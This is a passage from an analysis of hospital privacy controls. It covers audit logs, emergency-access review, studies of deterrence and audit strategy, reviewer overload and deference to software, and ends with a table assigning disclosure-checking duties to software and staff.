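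A clinic can usually correct a wrong refusal with a telephone call, unless the patient needs treatment at once. A wrong disclosure to another health organisation can sometimes be contained, because the recipient has its own duty of confidentiality and may agree to delete the file. But if a clinic faxes a patient's HIV status to his employer, a later audit cannot undo the disclosure. Checking before disclosure therefore suits messages that leave the organisation, particularly those to recipients outside health care. When a doctor is treating an unconscious patient, it makes more sense to open the record immediately and review the access the next day.

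That examination needs a good log. The Australian log records who opened a record and when, whose record it was and what information they saw. An auditor of outgoing messages would also need:

- the recipient and the stated purpose;
- the employee's role and assignments at that moment, since a medical student may have changed department by the time of the audit;
- the authorisation or other record that the gate relied on;
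- the version of the policy in force, and the decisions of the program and any reviewer.

The system should record each emergency access automatically. Only 28% of the Australian respondents made their own record of each one, and the OAIC found nearly all of those records incomplete when it compared them with the central log.

Audits can also deter misuse. Jiang and colleagues studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre whom a monitoring system had caught opening records without a work reason in the first seven months of 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that it had identified the access and that such access violated privacy. Only 2% of this group did it again in the study period, compared with 40% of the 225 who received no email.

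The difference is too large to dismiss, though the study covers a single hospital and one author works for Protenus, a company that sells such monitoring. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but describes the choice of employees for the email as random. The study can't show whether monitoring discourages a first offence, but it suggests that speed matters, since more than a quarter of the unwarned group's repeat violations came within ten days, before a quarterly audit would have found the first one.

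Hospitals with a limited budget have to decide which accesses to inspect. Datta and colleagues treat this as a repeated game against employees who know the audit strategy and may adapt to it. In each round, the hospital chooses how many accesses of each type to inspect, such as those to celebrities' records and those to other patients'. It pays for inspections and loses reputation when a violation comes to light, with a larger loss if a regulator or newspaper finds it first. Their algorithm gives more weight to choices that have worked well. They measure its regret, meaning how much worse the hospital does on average than it would have done with the best fixed plan in hindsight. For N possible choices and T rounds, regret is at most about

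2√(2 ln N / T)

Regret therefore approaches zero, but halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, so a hospital that audits once a quarter would learn very slowly.

Automated searches can reduce the number of lookups that people need to review. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which pattern-recognition software examined 7.3 million lookups, and the hospital passed 29 possible cases of misuse to managers. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't measure how many cases the software missed.

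Patients can also help check who opens their records. Participants in Irish focus groups, in *What influences a person's willingness to share health information*, thought that letting patients see who had opened their records would deter relatives and neighbours from looking. But a list of names alone can make patients uneasy. One patient quoted in *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* (2026) saw that an unfamiliar health worker had opened old reports, could not tell why, and felt uncomfortable. Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly so that a patient would see "works with Dr Osei, whom you saw on 3 March" beside a nurse's name.

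### Overloaded and deferential reviewers

The reviewer's error rate probably rises with the workload, although the referral formula treats it as fixed. A reviewer with seven working hours and 60 referrals has seven minutes for each. If a new filter raises the number to 300, the reviewer has 84 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find a paper authorisation. The Norwegian simulation *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its overrides, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

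Busy reviewers may also defer to the software, as Citron found with officials who hear appeals against automated decisions. Suppose that when the program marks messages "probably lawful", the reviewer misses 60% of unlawful flows instead of 10%. In the earlier example, referring a message with a 10% chance of being unlawful would cost $72.25, while refusing it would cost $45. Referral would be the cheapest option only when the chance of a message being unlawful was between about 3.1% and 5.8%. If the reviewer missed more than about 74% of unlawful flows, referral would never be the cheapest option.

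A clinic can measure this by slipping test messages with known answers into the queue. It can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the program's, and limit referrals to the number they can examine properly. If too many messages qualify for review, the clinic should refer those where review saves the most money per minute and apply whichever automatic decision costs less to the rest.

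Every referral also exposes information to another person. If a reviewer opens Ana's whole file to settle a question about a signature, the review may use more than the minimum necessary. To check whether her authorisation covers a disclosure, the reviewer needs the form, any revocation, the recipient and a description of what the clinic wants to send, but usually not the test result. The clinic could show these items first, open more of the file only if the reviewer asks, and log what the reviewer sees.

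Monitoring systems raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they work better with more data. A system that uses diagnoses to explain accesses has to process every patient's diagnosis, and a compliance officer who reads the explanation "diabetes nurse, patient has diabetes" learns Ana's diagnosis. The system could show the officer only the accesses it cannot explain, but the officer would then find it harder to notice false explanations.

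Staff lose some privacy too. Hospital employees in Hystad's survey listed feeling mistrusted and watched as a problem with having to justify access, although they ranked it below practical complaints such as reasons missing from the menu. *Big brother or big opportunity?* (2025), a study of how 16 organisations use data from their record systems' logs, also found mistrust. Staff may cooperate more if a hospital uses its audit log only for privacy and security, and not to time how fast nurses work.

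### Who should do what

The following division of work assumes a clinic with reasonably complete electronic records:

| Duty | Who or what should do it | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Classifier, with spot checks by a person | It leaves in a local abbreviation or an unusual detail that identifies the patient |
| Checking the recipient's role | Gate, using staff and appointment records | The records are out of date, or omit a nurse who works with the patient's doctor |
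| Checking authorisation | Record check, with a person for unclear forms | The patient revoked it on paper and nobody entered the change |
| Limiting a routine disclosure | Gate that applies a written protocol | The protocol sends too much or too little in an unusual case |
| Judging a non-routine request | Person, who may use a language model to summarise the file | A hurried reviewer accepts the software's suggestion |
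| Judging a serious threat to safety | Person, with immediate access and an audit soon afterwards | Staff use the override for convenience, or hesitate in a real emergency |
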